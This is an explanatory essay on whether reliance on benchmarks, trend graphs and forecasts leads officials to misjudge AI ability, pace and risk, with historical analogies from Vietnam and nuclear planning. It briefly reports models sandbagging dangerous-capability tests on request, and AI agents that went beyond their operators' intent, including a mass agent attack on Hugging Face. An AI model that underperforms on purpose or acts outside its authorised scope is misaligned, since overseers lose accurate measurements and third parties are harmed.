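# Trust in Metrics and the Misjudging of AI Progress by Decision Makers

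## What decision makers rely on, and what counts as misjudging AI

Ministers, legislators, procurement officials and company executives decide how governments and firms buy, use, release and regulate artificial intelligence. Few of them test AI systems themselves, and they often learn about the systems from other people's test scores, trend graphs and forecasts. Some critics say this habit leads to technocratic confidence, meaning more certainty about a decision than the formal measurements behind it support. In their view, decision makers misjudge how fast AI is improving and how dangerous it is because they trust the numbers too much. Others think officials who ignore the numbers do worse.

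Decision makers ordinarily have to choose whether to act on AI metrics that come with warnings about their limits, as a British case shows. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September, the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks which leading AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan also described a summer of incidents in which AI agents had done things their operators never intended, and listed funding for the response, including £115 million for two programmes on AI biosecurity and on handling agent incidents. The doubling figure came from the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. The figure seems to call for urgency, but AISI warned in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where it published the estimate,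 that its evidence did not show how the pace would develop or how the models would fare against real networks with active defences.

### The figures

The most common figure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for policymakers and journalists, likens benchmarks to standardized school tests, typically with one dataset of questions and another of expected answers. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns a point when its final answer exactly matches the key. Governments receive such scores in summarized form. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, written partly for governments, reports that models complete 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

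Combined indices put the results on a single scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rates models in Elo points, a unit borrowed from chess. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, describes the center's chart as showing American models climbing from about 100 points in January 2024 to about 1,250 by spring 2026, while the best Chinese model stood near 800. Such a chart fits on a briefing slide and shows who is ahead, but not what the leading model is better at.

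Trend graphs plot such results against release dates and fit a curve. The best known use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The commentator foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point, because single points have large errors. This is sensible, but slopes are estimates too. AISI put the doubling time for hacking tasks at eight months in November 2025, and at 4.7 months by February 2026.

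Forecasts project a trend or a hunch into the future and attach a probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit, told a US Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards. In their conference slides *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act as a place where benchmarks already drive high-stakes decisions. That article sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk.

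Decision makers also rely on figures about the business of AI. User counts and revenue show how widely a product is used and what people will pay for it. They are poor evidence of ability, since a laboratory can hold back its strongest model and a mediocre one can sell well. Some company figures concern speed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) put the pace of Anthropic's development work at twice that of a year earlier. Compendia such as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), whose readers include policymakers and executives, bring all these kinds of figures together. That report records rising scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, but also warns that progress is outpacing the tests used to measure it.

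### Terms for judging a figure

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on AIME questions would not predict how well a model calculates with large numbers. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample covers only academic work up to 2024, so those shares may not hold for the tests that government institutes run now.

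A test has reached *saturation* when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them or show the upper limit of their ability. This happened to AISI with the tests behind Narayan's figure. Two recent models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, even though the testers had capped how much text each could process. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

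*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the slides, uses an index to measure how common this is. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap, a measure of statistical noise. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division, so it approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which means the gap was at most about 0.6 standard errors.

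The "nearly half" result is less firm than it looks. The researchers computed the noise as if a test with n questions had only √n of them, so that huge tests would not dominate. This makes real differences harder to detect. When they used the full n, the benchmarks kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index also rises when the top models' scores are close together, even if all of those scores are low. Saturation can also be good news, because close scores near full marks on a valid test may mean that the models have mastered the task.

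*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. If a regulator requires a minimum score on a known test, developers will train for that test, and scores will rise faster than the ability behind them. In *Compass and certificate*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo argues that scores may still rank models correctly after their absolute level has stopped meaning much. Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new, harder test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The ranking is enough for an official who wants to know which of two models is better, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires a meaningful absolute level. Koyejo adds that rankings can also become unreliable, for instance when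 some developers train for a test and others do not.

A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, quotes one from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the top of the range is more than six times the bottom. Many figures are published without a range. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Even a narrow interval accounts only for noise in the measurement and doesn't show whether the test measures the right thing.

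*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A single forecast, such as Kokotajlo's 50% for automated AI research by the end of 2028, cannot be well or badly calibrated, because the event will either happen or not. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about fifty of every hundred forecasts they make at 50% should come true.

### Ability, pace and risk

Misjudging AI can mean being wrong about its present ability, its pace or its risk. Present ability is what the best systems can do now, and pace is how quickly that ability is changing. Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be, given who can use the system, what safeguards it has and how well its possible victims defend themselves.

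One test result from December 2026 shows how the three differ. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which models practise attacks. AISI had given it stronger security controls than an earlier range and had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

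The result leaves little doubt that these models can compromise a fairly secure simulated network without human help. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI, which built the test, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". But a reader of the headline could misjudge the risk, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. A minister would be right to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-secured simulated network, but would go beyond the evidence, and quite possibly be wrong, in concluding that any customer could now use the public version to break into a real company.

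The opposite inference, that a simulation has no bearing on real danger, would be just as careless. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the centre called for organisations to reassess their resilience at once. That advice may well be right, but it draws on a view of attackers and defenders that scores on the range don't provide.

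### Four claims inside one question

The suspicion that trust in metrics makes decision makers misjudge AI bundles together four claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand:

1. Decision makers rely on the figures, in the sense that different figures would have led to different decisions.
2. Decision makers misjudge AI's ability, pace or risk.
3. Their errors lean in one direction, towards overestimating or towards underestimating.
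4. Reliance on the figures causes the errors.

Reliance is hard to establish because decision makers can quote a number without acting on it. Narayan's statement cited both the doubling time and the summer's incidents, and either could have prompted the spending, or neither. Three weeks later, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the minister thought AI testing was not enough. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he gave weight to warnings from AI companies and their employees. American senators received a similar mixture of evidence on 30 September. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had shared a message board and about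 700 had taken part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. His written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), called it critical that policymakers have reliable, factual information. Yet when the senators debated whether to slow AI down, much of the argument was about whether China would do the same, which none of those counts could settle.

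To say that decision makers misjudged AI, we need something to compare their judgments with. We can check judgments of ability against later and better tests, and old forecasts of pace against what happened. Judgments of risk are harder to check, because a grave danger may pass without harm and the record of harm has gaps. Senator Andy Kim worried at the same hearing that many agent incidents may never become public.

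Examples of both overestimating and underestimating AI are easy to find. Radiology is a familiar case of overestimation. Aspen Digital suggests that strong early benchmark results may have discouraged people from entering the field, even though hospitals were short of radiologists. AISI, in contrast, underestimated how well AI would do on its own cyber range. Better measurement is the natural remedy if errors fall in both directions like this, but if they tend to fall in one direction, decision makers could adjust for that even with existing measurements.

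Showing that reliance on metrics causes officials to misjudge AI requires a comparison with officials who rely on something else. Suppose that seven out of ten officials who follow benchmark scores closely turn out to be wrong about AI. The scores would not be to blame if AI is simply hard to judge and, of ten officials who rely on advisers' impressions, lobbyists, or an afternoon with a chatbot, perhaps eight would be wrong. Even a difference between the groups can mislead, because officials who seek out numbers may differ from their colleagues in training or temperament, and the hardest decisions may attract the most numbers. The cleanest design would give a random half of the officials the figures and the other half a description in words of the same system, then compare how accurate and how certain each half is. The comparison has to include certainty because technocratic confidence means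 being surer than the evidence allows, and someone can become a little more accurate while also becoming far too confident.

There are three competing explanations for these errors. The first is that decision makers who trust numbers come to treat whatever nobody has measured as unimportant or unreal, a mistake known as the McNamara fallacy after the US defence secretary of the 1960s. The second is that neglecting numbers is the greater danger, because people who set measurements aside fall back on intuitions that rapid progress has already made outdated. The third is that incentives are to blame, because officials and companies select and interpret figures to suit their budgets, sales or political aims, and would make much the same errors with other evidence.

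## The case that reliance on numbers misleads leaders

The American market researcher Daniel Yankelovich coined the term "McNamara fallacy" in a speech to sales executives in New York in October 1971. Robert McNamara had been an executive at the Ford Motor Company before he ran the Pentagon from 1961 to 1968, and Yankelovich had done research for Ford in McNamara's time. According to Sketchplanations' *The McNamara Fallacy*, that research covered both buyers' demographics and what small cars meant to people. Ford kept the demographics and discarded the findings about meaning, although Yankelovich thought those mattered more.

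Yankelovich described the fallacy in four steps. First, a manager measures whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. The manager then disregards whatever is hard to measure, or gives it an arbitrary number, which Yankelovich called artificial and misleading. Next, the manager presumes that what is hard to measure can't be very important ("blindness"), and finally that it doesn't exist ("suicide"). Yankelovich thought business and government had been right to celebrate McNamara's methods, but he objected to what happened when people took them to their logical extreme.

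In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller used the term "metric fixation" for the beliefs that standardized numbers can replace judgement built on experience, that publishing them makes an institution accountable, and that rewards tied to them are the best way to motivate people. He thinks problems usually start when managers use numbers to control people whose work they don't understand. He doesn't object to professionals using measurements to check their own work.

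In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that a narrow measure can damage the thing measured as well as misdescribe it. Distant administrators can govern only what their records show, so they simplify the world until it fits the records. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, for example, officials who wanted timber counted little else, then replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce that were easy to count. The first crop did very well, but later crops did worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and the living things in it, which kept the soil fertile but did not appear in their records.

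### Four ways a figure can mislead

These critics describe several mechanisms at once. They are worth separating, because they produce different errors and need different remedies.

One mistake leaders make with numbers is to confuse a proxy with what it stands for. A leader wants to know something that is hard to observe, receives a figure for something that usually goes along with it, and comes to treat the two as the same. This can happen even when the figure is accurate and everyone who handled it was honest.

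A different mistake is to leave a factor out of a calculation because nobody has a number for it. A planner who does this has in effect set the factor at zero, which makes the plan look too good if the factor is a drawback and too poor if it is a benefit.

Gaming occurs when people improve a figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Muller discusses surgeons who became reluctant to operate on the sickest people once their patients' death rates became public. Gaming moves a figure in the direction that is rewarded, so an outsider who knows the reward can often guess whether the figure is too high or too low.

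False precision means taking a figure to be more exact than the measurement behind it. *The War in Numbers*, a chapter in a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War, describes how President Lyndon Johnson received a daily count of the previous day's American dead that included only the deaths already reported to the office that compiled it. The true toll was often much higher, and Johnson probably did not know this. Of the four mechanisms, false precision is the closest to technocratic confidence, because it makes leaders too sure even when the estimate is about right.

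### Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam could not easily measure progress by territory, since their side already nominally held all of South Vietnam. General William Westmoreland, who took command in 1964, relied heavily on attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas could replace them. Planners called the moment when losses would overtake replacements the crossover point. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* argues that the body count, the tally of enemy dead, became the statistic on which everything else depended because there seemed to be no other way to tell whether the crossover point was near.

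The body count was open to gaming from the start because officers knew their superiors judged them by it. In a 1970 Army study, junior officers described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies. In a survey published in 1977, 61% of 173 generals who had served in Vietnam thought units had often inflated the count. Units also counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers. During Operation Speedy Express, American forces reported more than 10,000 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, and an Army inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

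An invented example shows why false reports of enemy deaths mattered so much to a strategy of attrition. Suppose headquarters receives reports of 100,000 enemy dead in a year, and the enemy finds 80,000 replacements. By these figures, the enemy has shrunk by 20,000 and the crossover point has passed. But if 30% of the reported deaths are false, the enemy has lost only 70,000 soldiers and has grown by 10,000.

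In general, if *B* is the reported number of dead, *f* the false share and *R* the number of replacements, enemy strength changes by *R* − (1 − *f*)*B*. The enemy shrinks only if *f* is smaller than 1 − *R*/*B*, which in this example is 20%. Judging whether the strategy was working therefore required fairly accurate figures for both the rate of false reporting and the number of replacements, which was also an estimate. Small errors in two large numbers can easily reverse the sign of their difference.

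The count also often missed soldiers who died of wounds or disease, or under bombs far from any American patrol. If we add 15,000 such deaths to the invented example, the enemy loses 85,000 and shrinks by 5,000 after all. Something similar may have happened in the real war. The official American total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 communist soldiers killed, and Pentagon officials thought it should be about 30% lower. Vietnam's defence ministry has since reported 849,018 military dead for 1955 to 1975, about a third of them outside combat, with at least 300,000 more still missing. So the American total may not have been exaggerated, even though many of the individual reports behind it were.

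Inflated body counts were a problem in Vietnam, but the deeper fault was using the body count as a proxy for progress. Washington could not have learned from even a perfect count how many losses Hanoi was prepared to bear, or whom the villagers supported. In early 1962 Brigadier General Edward Lansdale reportedly told McNamara that his list of metrics for the war lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it because nobody could measure it.

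The Americans later tried to measure conditions in the villages. Travis (1990) explains in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* that they had two main policies, attrition and pacification, and built reporting systems to measure the progress of each. Pacification meant securing the countryside and winning its people over to the Saigon government, and the Americans measured it with the Hamlet Evaluation System. From 1967, American advisers graded every hamlet in their districts each month on eighteen indicators, half on security and half on development. Grades ran from A to E, with a separate V for hamlets under Viet Cong control. A computer combined the grades, and headquarters counted people in A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, describes the advisers as "embodied sensors" who turned what they saw of village life into a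 form that a machine could read.

In late 1967 American officials announced that 67% of South Vietnam's people lived in relative security. Weeks later the Tet Offensive struck towns and cities across the country. The share fell to about 60%, then rose above 90% in the early 1970s. South Vietnam collapsed in 1975 under a conventional invasion by the North's army, a danger that the hamlet grades behind these figures had never measured. A leader who used the grades to judge whether the South would survive made the same mistake as one who used the body count that way.

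The system did have defenders as a measure of the villages themselves. The Simulmatics Corporation reviewed it in 1968 under a Pentagon contract and judged it broadly sound for tracking the country as a whole. Critics objected that the grades rested on advisers' impressions and that advisers could skew them. The military then replaced the grades with more factual multiple-choice questions and applied weights that the advisers did not know, which made it harder to aim for a particular result. These changes were a sensible response to gaming, but they do not correct a poor proxy.

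Soldiers and analysts still disagree about what to learn from this. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, complained that measures in Afghanistan focused too much on enemy activity, and proposed fixing this with something like the hamlet system. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarizes a study by Ben Connable of the RAND Corporation, who blamed poor assessments of such wars on relying too much on aggregated figures of any kind.

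Westmoreland also probably relied on the body count less than the popular story claims. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, drew on Gregory Daddis's history *No Sure Victory* to argue that Westmoreland knew the count's limits and followed many other measures. On this account, the worst inaccuracies and the real over-reliance arose in the field, where the count shaped what units did. If that is right, Vietnam is stronger evidence that subordinates game metrics than that leaders trust them too readily. It would also be harder to blame the generals' optimism on one bad number, since they had many other measures.

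### The systems analysts' reply

Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith had worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis office, which compared military options using explicit models of cost and effect. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) records that Enthoven headed the office as an assistant secretary from 1965 to 1969. They replied to critics that their office had played little part in running the war and had doubted the figures that came out of the war. They thought the trouble was that Washington had analyzed Vietnam too little. They were not neutral observers, and Time's review of the book, *Too Little McNamara?*, noted their "special perch" inside the office but found their case for McNamara strong.

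The record supports much of the reply. The office's best-known work was on weapons and force levels, and commanders in Saigon decided how to fight. In 1967 Enthoven's analysts told McNamara that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore hold its losses to a level it could bear. If so, more American troops would not bring the crossover point any closer. This argument against attrition was quantitative, and it was better than those most of the optimists made.

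OASD (Systems Analysis) had little say in the war, but it did a great deal to measure it. The office produced fifty issues of a *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, with articles on casualties, population security, the cost of the war and much else. It doubted some of the figures but worked with them for years.

The reply also defends an office, but Yankelovich was criticizing a habit that came from McNamara's own demands. The journalist David Halberstam, admittedly one of McNamara's harshest critics, described a briefing at Danang in 1965 at which McNamara interrupted a Marine colonel's account of the local situation and restated it in numbers. The colonel immediately began giving percentages for everything, so blatantly that a reporter had to leave the tent laughing. McNamara later called the colonel one of the finest officers he had ever met. Any ambitious officer in Vietnam could have learned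 from such reactions to report in numbers, without a systems analyst being involved.

### The fire that nuclear planners left out

Vietnam is an unclear test of this view because the effects of the false reports, the bad proxy and a failing strategy are hard to separate. American nuclear planning is a clearer case of omission. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Eden asked why war planners had carefully predicted blast damage from nuclear weapons for half a century but left out fire damage. A nuclear explosion is hot enough to ignite a city at many points at once, and the fires can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm.

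She attributes this to how organizations define their problems. The US Air Force entered the Second World War with a doctrine of precision bombing, so its analysts studied how explosions damage particular buildings. By the early 1950s they had a scale of vulnerability numbers that predicted blast damage quite accurately, and weapons tests refined it. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, an introduction to declassified documents on the subject, describes how testers in Nevada in 1953 made a house highly fire-resistant before exposing it to a nuclear explosion, so that they could measure the blast better. Each round of work improved knowledge of blast damage without reducing the uncertainty about fire damage.

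The planners knew that nuclear weapons start fires, but they thought the weather and other variables made the extent of the damage impossible to predict. The historian Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, suspected a further motive, perhaps that they found mass fire too horrible to contemplate or feared that the public would. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, answered that she had considered both possibilities and that neither seemed important.

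In November 1960 the White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told President Eisenhower that the new war plan treated blast as the only criterion of damage. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates and the head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, made similar objections. The planning staff replied in a June 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur", and left them out. In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire about as reliably as blast, and Brode's team later developed a method for doing so. But in the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research. He told Eden that "fire is gravy" and that there was no particular need to measure it.

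The war plan gave fire a weight of zero, which had much the same effect on its calculations as assuming that fire was unreal or harmless. Colley believed neither, so he had not reached the last of Yankelovich's steps.

Estimates of how far this understated the damage vary widely. Burr quotes Eden's "very conservative" estimate that mass fires double the damage from modern nuclear weapons. *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, published by CISAC, her research centre at Stanford, quotes a passage from the book in which a firestorm reaches two to five times farther than blast damage. Because area grows with the square of distance, such a fire would cover four to twenty-five times the area, whereas covering double the area requires reaching only about 1.4 times as far. The safer reading is that mass fires at least double the damage.

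Because of their omission, the planners underestimated what each weapon would destroy. *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) argues that this let them demand a far larger arsenal than they needed.

Zimmerman disputed the physics in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire* (2005), objecting that the comparison depends on how high the bomb explodes. Planners would choose a height that maximizes blast, he argued, but Eden's opening example, an explosion over the Pentagon, used a lower one. He added that no reliable calculations of mass fire existed before the 1980s, and accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy. In a subsequent set of letters, *Book Review on Fire* (2005), Eden pointed out that Zimmerman had the yield and the height of the explosion wrong, and that the book argues against explanations from organizational self-interest, let alone conspiracy. Zimmerman apologized for the figures but maintained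 that, to compare a 300-kiloton weapon fairly with the Hiroshima bomb, Eden should have assumed an explosion at about 5,000 feet instead of 1,500. Brode, who had an interest in the dispute because the book relies on his research, replied that the lower height was not unreasonable for an attack on the Pentagon, which has several floors underground. He also recalled that civil engineers had helped to design the early targeting methods, but no comparable experts on fire had taken part.

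Eden has conceded that treating the science as settled was her own best judgement and carried some risk. The size of the planners' error is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that they made one. If nobody could calculate fire damage before the 1980s, the early planners had a good excuse for lacking a precise figure, but that hardly justifies using zero. Kistiakowsky and Burke could tell without a model that zero was wrong.

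The case supports a narrower lesson than general distrust of numbers. Brode's additional numbers would have corrected the war plan, but the man who rejected them did so because he saw no need to measure.

### AI benchmarks

Critics of AI testing make similar charges. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize quantitative benchmarks, and groups their complaints into nine categories. The reviewers work for the European Commission's research service and wrote partly for policymakers.

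Contamination, perhaps the easiest of these flaws to demonstrate, occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, so that correct answers may come from memorization rather than reasoning. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on problems from the programming site Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none added later. Anyone who saw only a combined score would have greatly overestimated GPT-4's skill at new problems. Developers seldom publish the information readers need to detect this. A study of 30 models in October 2024 found that only nine came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

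Weak construct validity is an instance of the proxy problem. In one medical study, a model identified collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy by recognizing the chest drains that doctors had already put in to treat them. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The original score accurately measured how often the model gave the right label, but a hospital would have learned little from it about how well the model could find untreated patients.

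Developers can game benchmarks. Recipes for scoring well on particular tests circulate online, and small changes to a prompt's wording or format can shift a result, so a company selling a model can report its most flattering score. Outsiders often can't check these scores. In one study of 24 leading language benchmarks, only four came with scripts to reproduce the results. Few benchmarks come with uncertainty estimates either, so scores can seem more precise than they are.

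The review also reports that when researchers compared existing medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted from AI, they found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks.

This evidence shows that benchmarks can fail in these ways, but not how often they do. Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critical paper, followed its references and citations, and kept only work whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks, leaving out most papers that propose new tests. This method favors reports of failure. Their collection also stops at the end of 2024, and some of its best examples concern models that are now several generations old.

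A sound test can also be used to support an unsound claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, illustrates this with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only about 65% of them correctly. The guide tells readers to ask what a developer is claiming, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. It applies these questions to three claims of increasing breadth.

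The narrowest claim drawn from a high GPQA score is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues find that GPQA mostly supports this claim. A broader claim, that the model can answer specialized questions across the sciences, would need evidence from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions without answer choices. The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability at graduate level, and they find GPQA largely inadequate to support it. That claim would need evidence from different kinds of reasoning, including some outside science, and evidence that GPQA scores correlate with results on other established tests.

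The guide describes its ratings as subjective, and other experts might draw the lines elsewhere. A model that does well on GPQA may also reason very well, but the score alone doesn't justify a minister in concluding either that it does or that it doesn't. The guide states that questionable readings of benchmarks are already shaping high-stakes decisions, but it names no official who made a worse decision because of GPQA. An example like that is needed to show that metrics mislead leaders, as opposed to customers or journalists.

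### Overestimates, underestimates or both

Many of the familiar examples of misleading metrics make AI look more capable than it is. Contamination and most gaming raise scores, and a reader who treats a narrow test as a measure of a broad ability will usually overestimate that ability.

Other flaws, such as saturation, can make models look less capable than they are. Developers may also want a low score. Eriksson and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", in which a developer deliberately understates what a model can do, for instance to avoid regulation. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while maintaining their performance on harmless tests. Because the researchers had asked for this behaviour, the experiment shows that sandbagging is feasible but not how common it is.

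Omissions can cause errors in either direction, as they did for the nuclear planners. A benchmark of tidy, self-contained questions may leave out the messy parts of a job that AI handles badly, and so overstate how useful a model would be at work. A benchmark that gives a model only one attempt, without tools or help from other models, may understate its ability.

The same score can even mislead in both directions at once. The review cites a finding by Ren and colleagues that results on many widely used safety benchmarks rise and fall with general ability. A more capable model therefore tends to look safer on them, even if its specific faults remain. An official could overestimate the model's safety and underestimate the harm it could do if misused. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise warn that invalid tests could lead to a false sense of security about unsafe systems or to needless restrictions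 on safe ones.

A benchmark can overstate AI systems' ability without overstating how fast they are improving. If leaked questions add ten points to last year's score and ten to this year's, both scores are too high but the gain between them is correct. Progress looks too fast only if this contamination is getting worse, and saturation makes it look too slow as scores approach the maximum.

If numbers mislead leaders, then leaders should therefore make mistakes of both kinds and be more certain than the figures justify. This makes the view hard to refute with any single bad forecast, which is a weakness in a theory. A critic can make it testable by naming the flaw that most affects a particular figure, for example by predicting that scores on an old public test will fall sharply on new questions of equal difficulty.

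## The case that ignoring numbers is the greater danger

Officials who distrust a measurement still have to decide, and they usually rely on their own judgement or an adviser's. People who consider ignoring numbers the greater danger think this does more damage than using a flawed measurement would. Vice Admiral Colley had no better estimate than Brode's when he cancelled the research on fire damage, but he was convinced he didn't need one.

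People who think ignoring numbers is the greater danger also argue that mistakes are harder to notice without them. Suppose one minister predicts that AI models will complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks by next summer, while another says the technology is overhyped. If the models complete 95%, the first minister is clearly wrong and can learn from the error, but the second can go on believing the same thing because the claim was too vague to test.

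### Formulas against experts

Much of the evidence for this view comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In the clinical method, an expert reviews the information about a person and forms an opinion. In the statistical or mechanical method, a formula combines the information the same way every time. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and the formula was nearly always at least as accurate as the expert.

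Grove and Meehl later collected 136 such comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula clearly won in 64 of them, the expert won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results statistically and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. The average gain is modest and ties are common, but an institution that always sided with its experts would often lose accuracy by doing so and seldom gain any.

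Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes described a study of graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that gave equal weight to grades, test scores and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them.

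This research supports fixed rules for combining evidence much more than it supports giving officials more figures. It does not prove that leaders who look at numbers do better than leaders who don't. In many of the studies, the experts had the same test scores as the formula but predicted less accurately because they weighed the scores in their heads. A minister who reads a page of benchmark results and forms an impression of AI is using this same clinical method.

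A reliable formula also needs many similar cases with known outcomes. Parole boards have thousands, but no government has a comparable record of decisions about releasing AI models, with a test score before each decision and a count of the harm afterwards. Models also change quickly, so a relationship between test scores and harm that held last year may not hold now. Meehl recognized that a rare fact can make a formula's prediction wrong, as when a formula predicts that a man will make his weekly trip to the cinema but he has just broken his leg.

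Some AI decisions meet the conditions. For example, a benefits office that uses AI to sort thousands of applications a month can check which test results predicted few mistakes and write a rule for choosing the next system. A decision about whether to slow down the whole industry does not meet the conditions.

### Systems analysis at the Pentagon

McNamara's Pentagon tried to bring explicit calculation into decisions that had no such track record. Before 1961 the American defence budget covered only one year, although many of the weapons in it would not be ready for three to ten years. It also divided the money by service and by type of spending, such as pay or procurement, which made it hard to see what the whole nuclear force cost.

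McNamara introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. DonVito (1969), in *The Essentials of a Planning-Programming-Budgeting System*, gives its purpose as providing managers with a better analytical basis for their decisions and for carrying them out. It worked in three stages:

1. In planning, officials stated what the forces were for and compared ways of achieving it.
2. In programming, they grouped forces by purpose, so that the Air Force's long-range missiles stood beside the Navy's, and projected the size and cost of each group several years ahead, including running costs.
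3. In budgeting, they turned the first year of the approved plan into a request to Congress.

Enthoven and Smith's *How Much Is Enough?* describes this system and defends the systems analysis inside it. An analyst began with an objective, listed the alternatives, and estimated what each would cost and achieve. The analyst then changed the assumptions to see whether the same alternative was still the best, a step that an official who merely collects figures skips.

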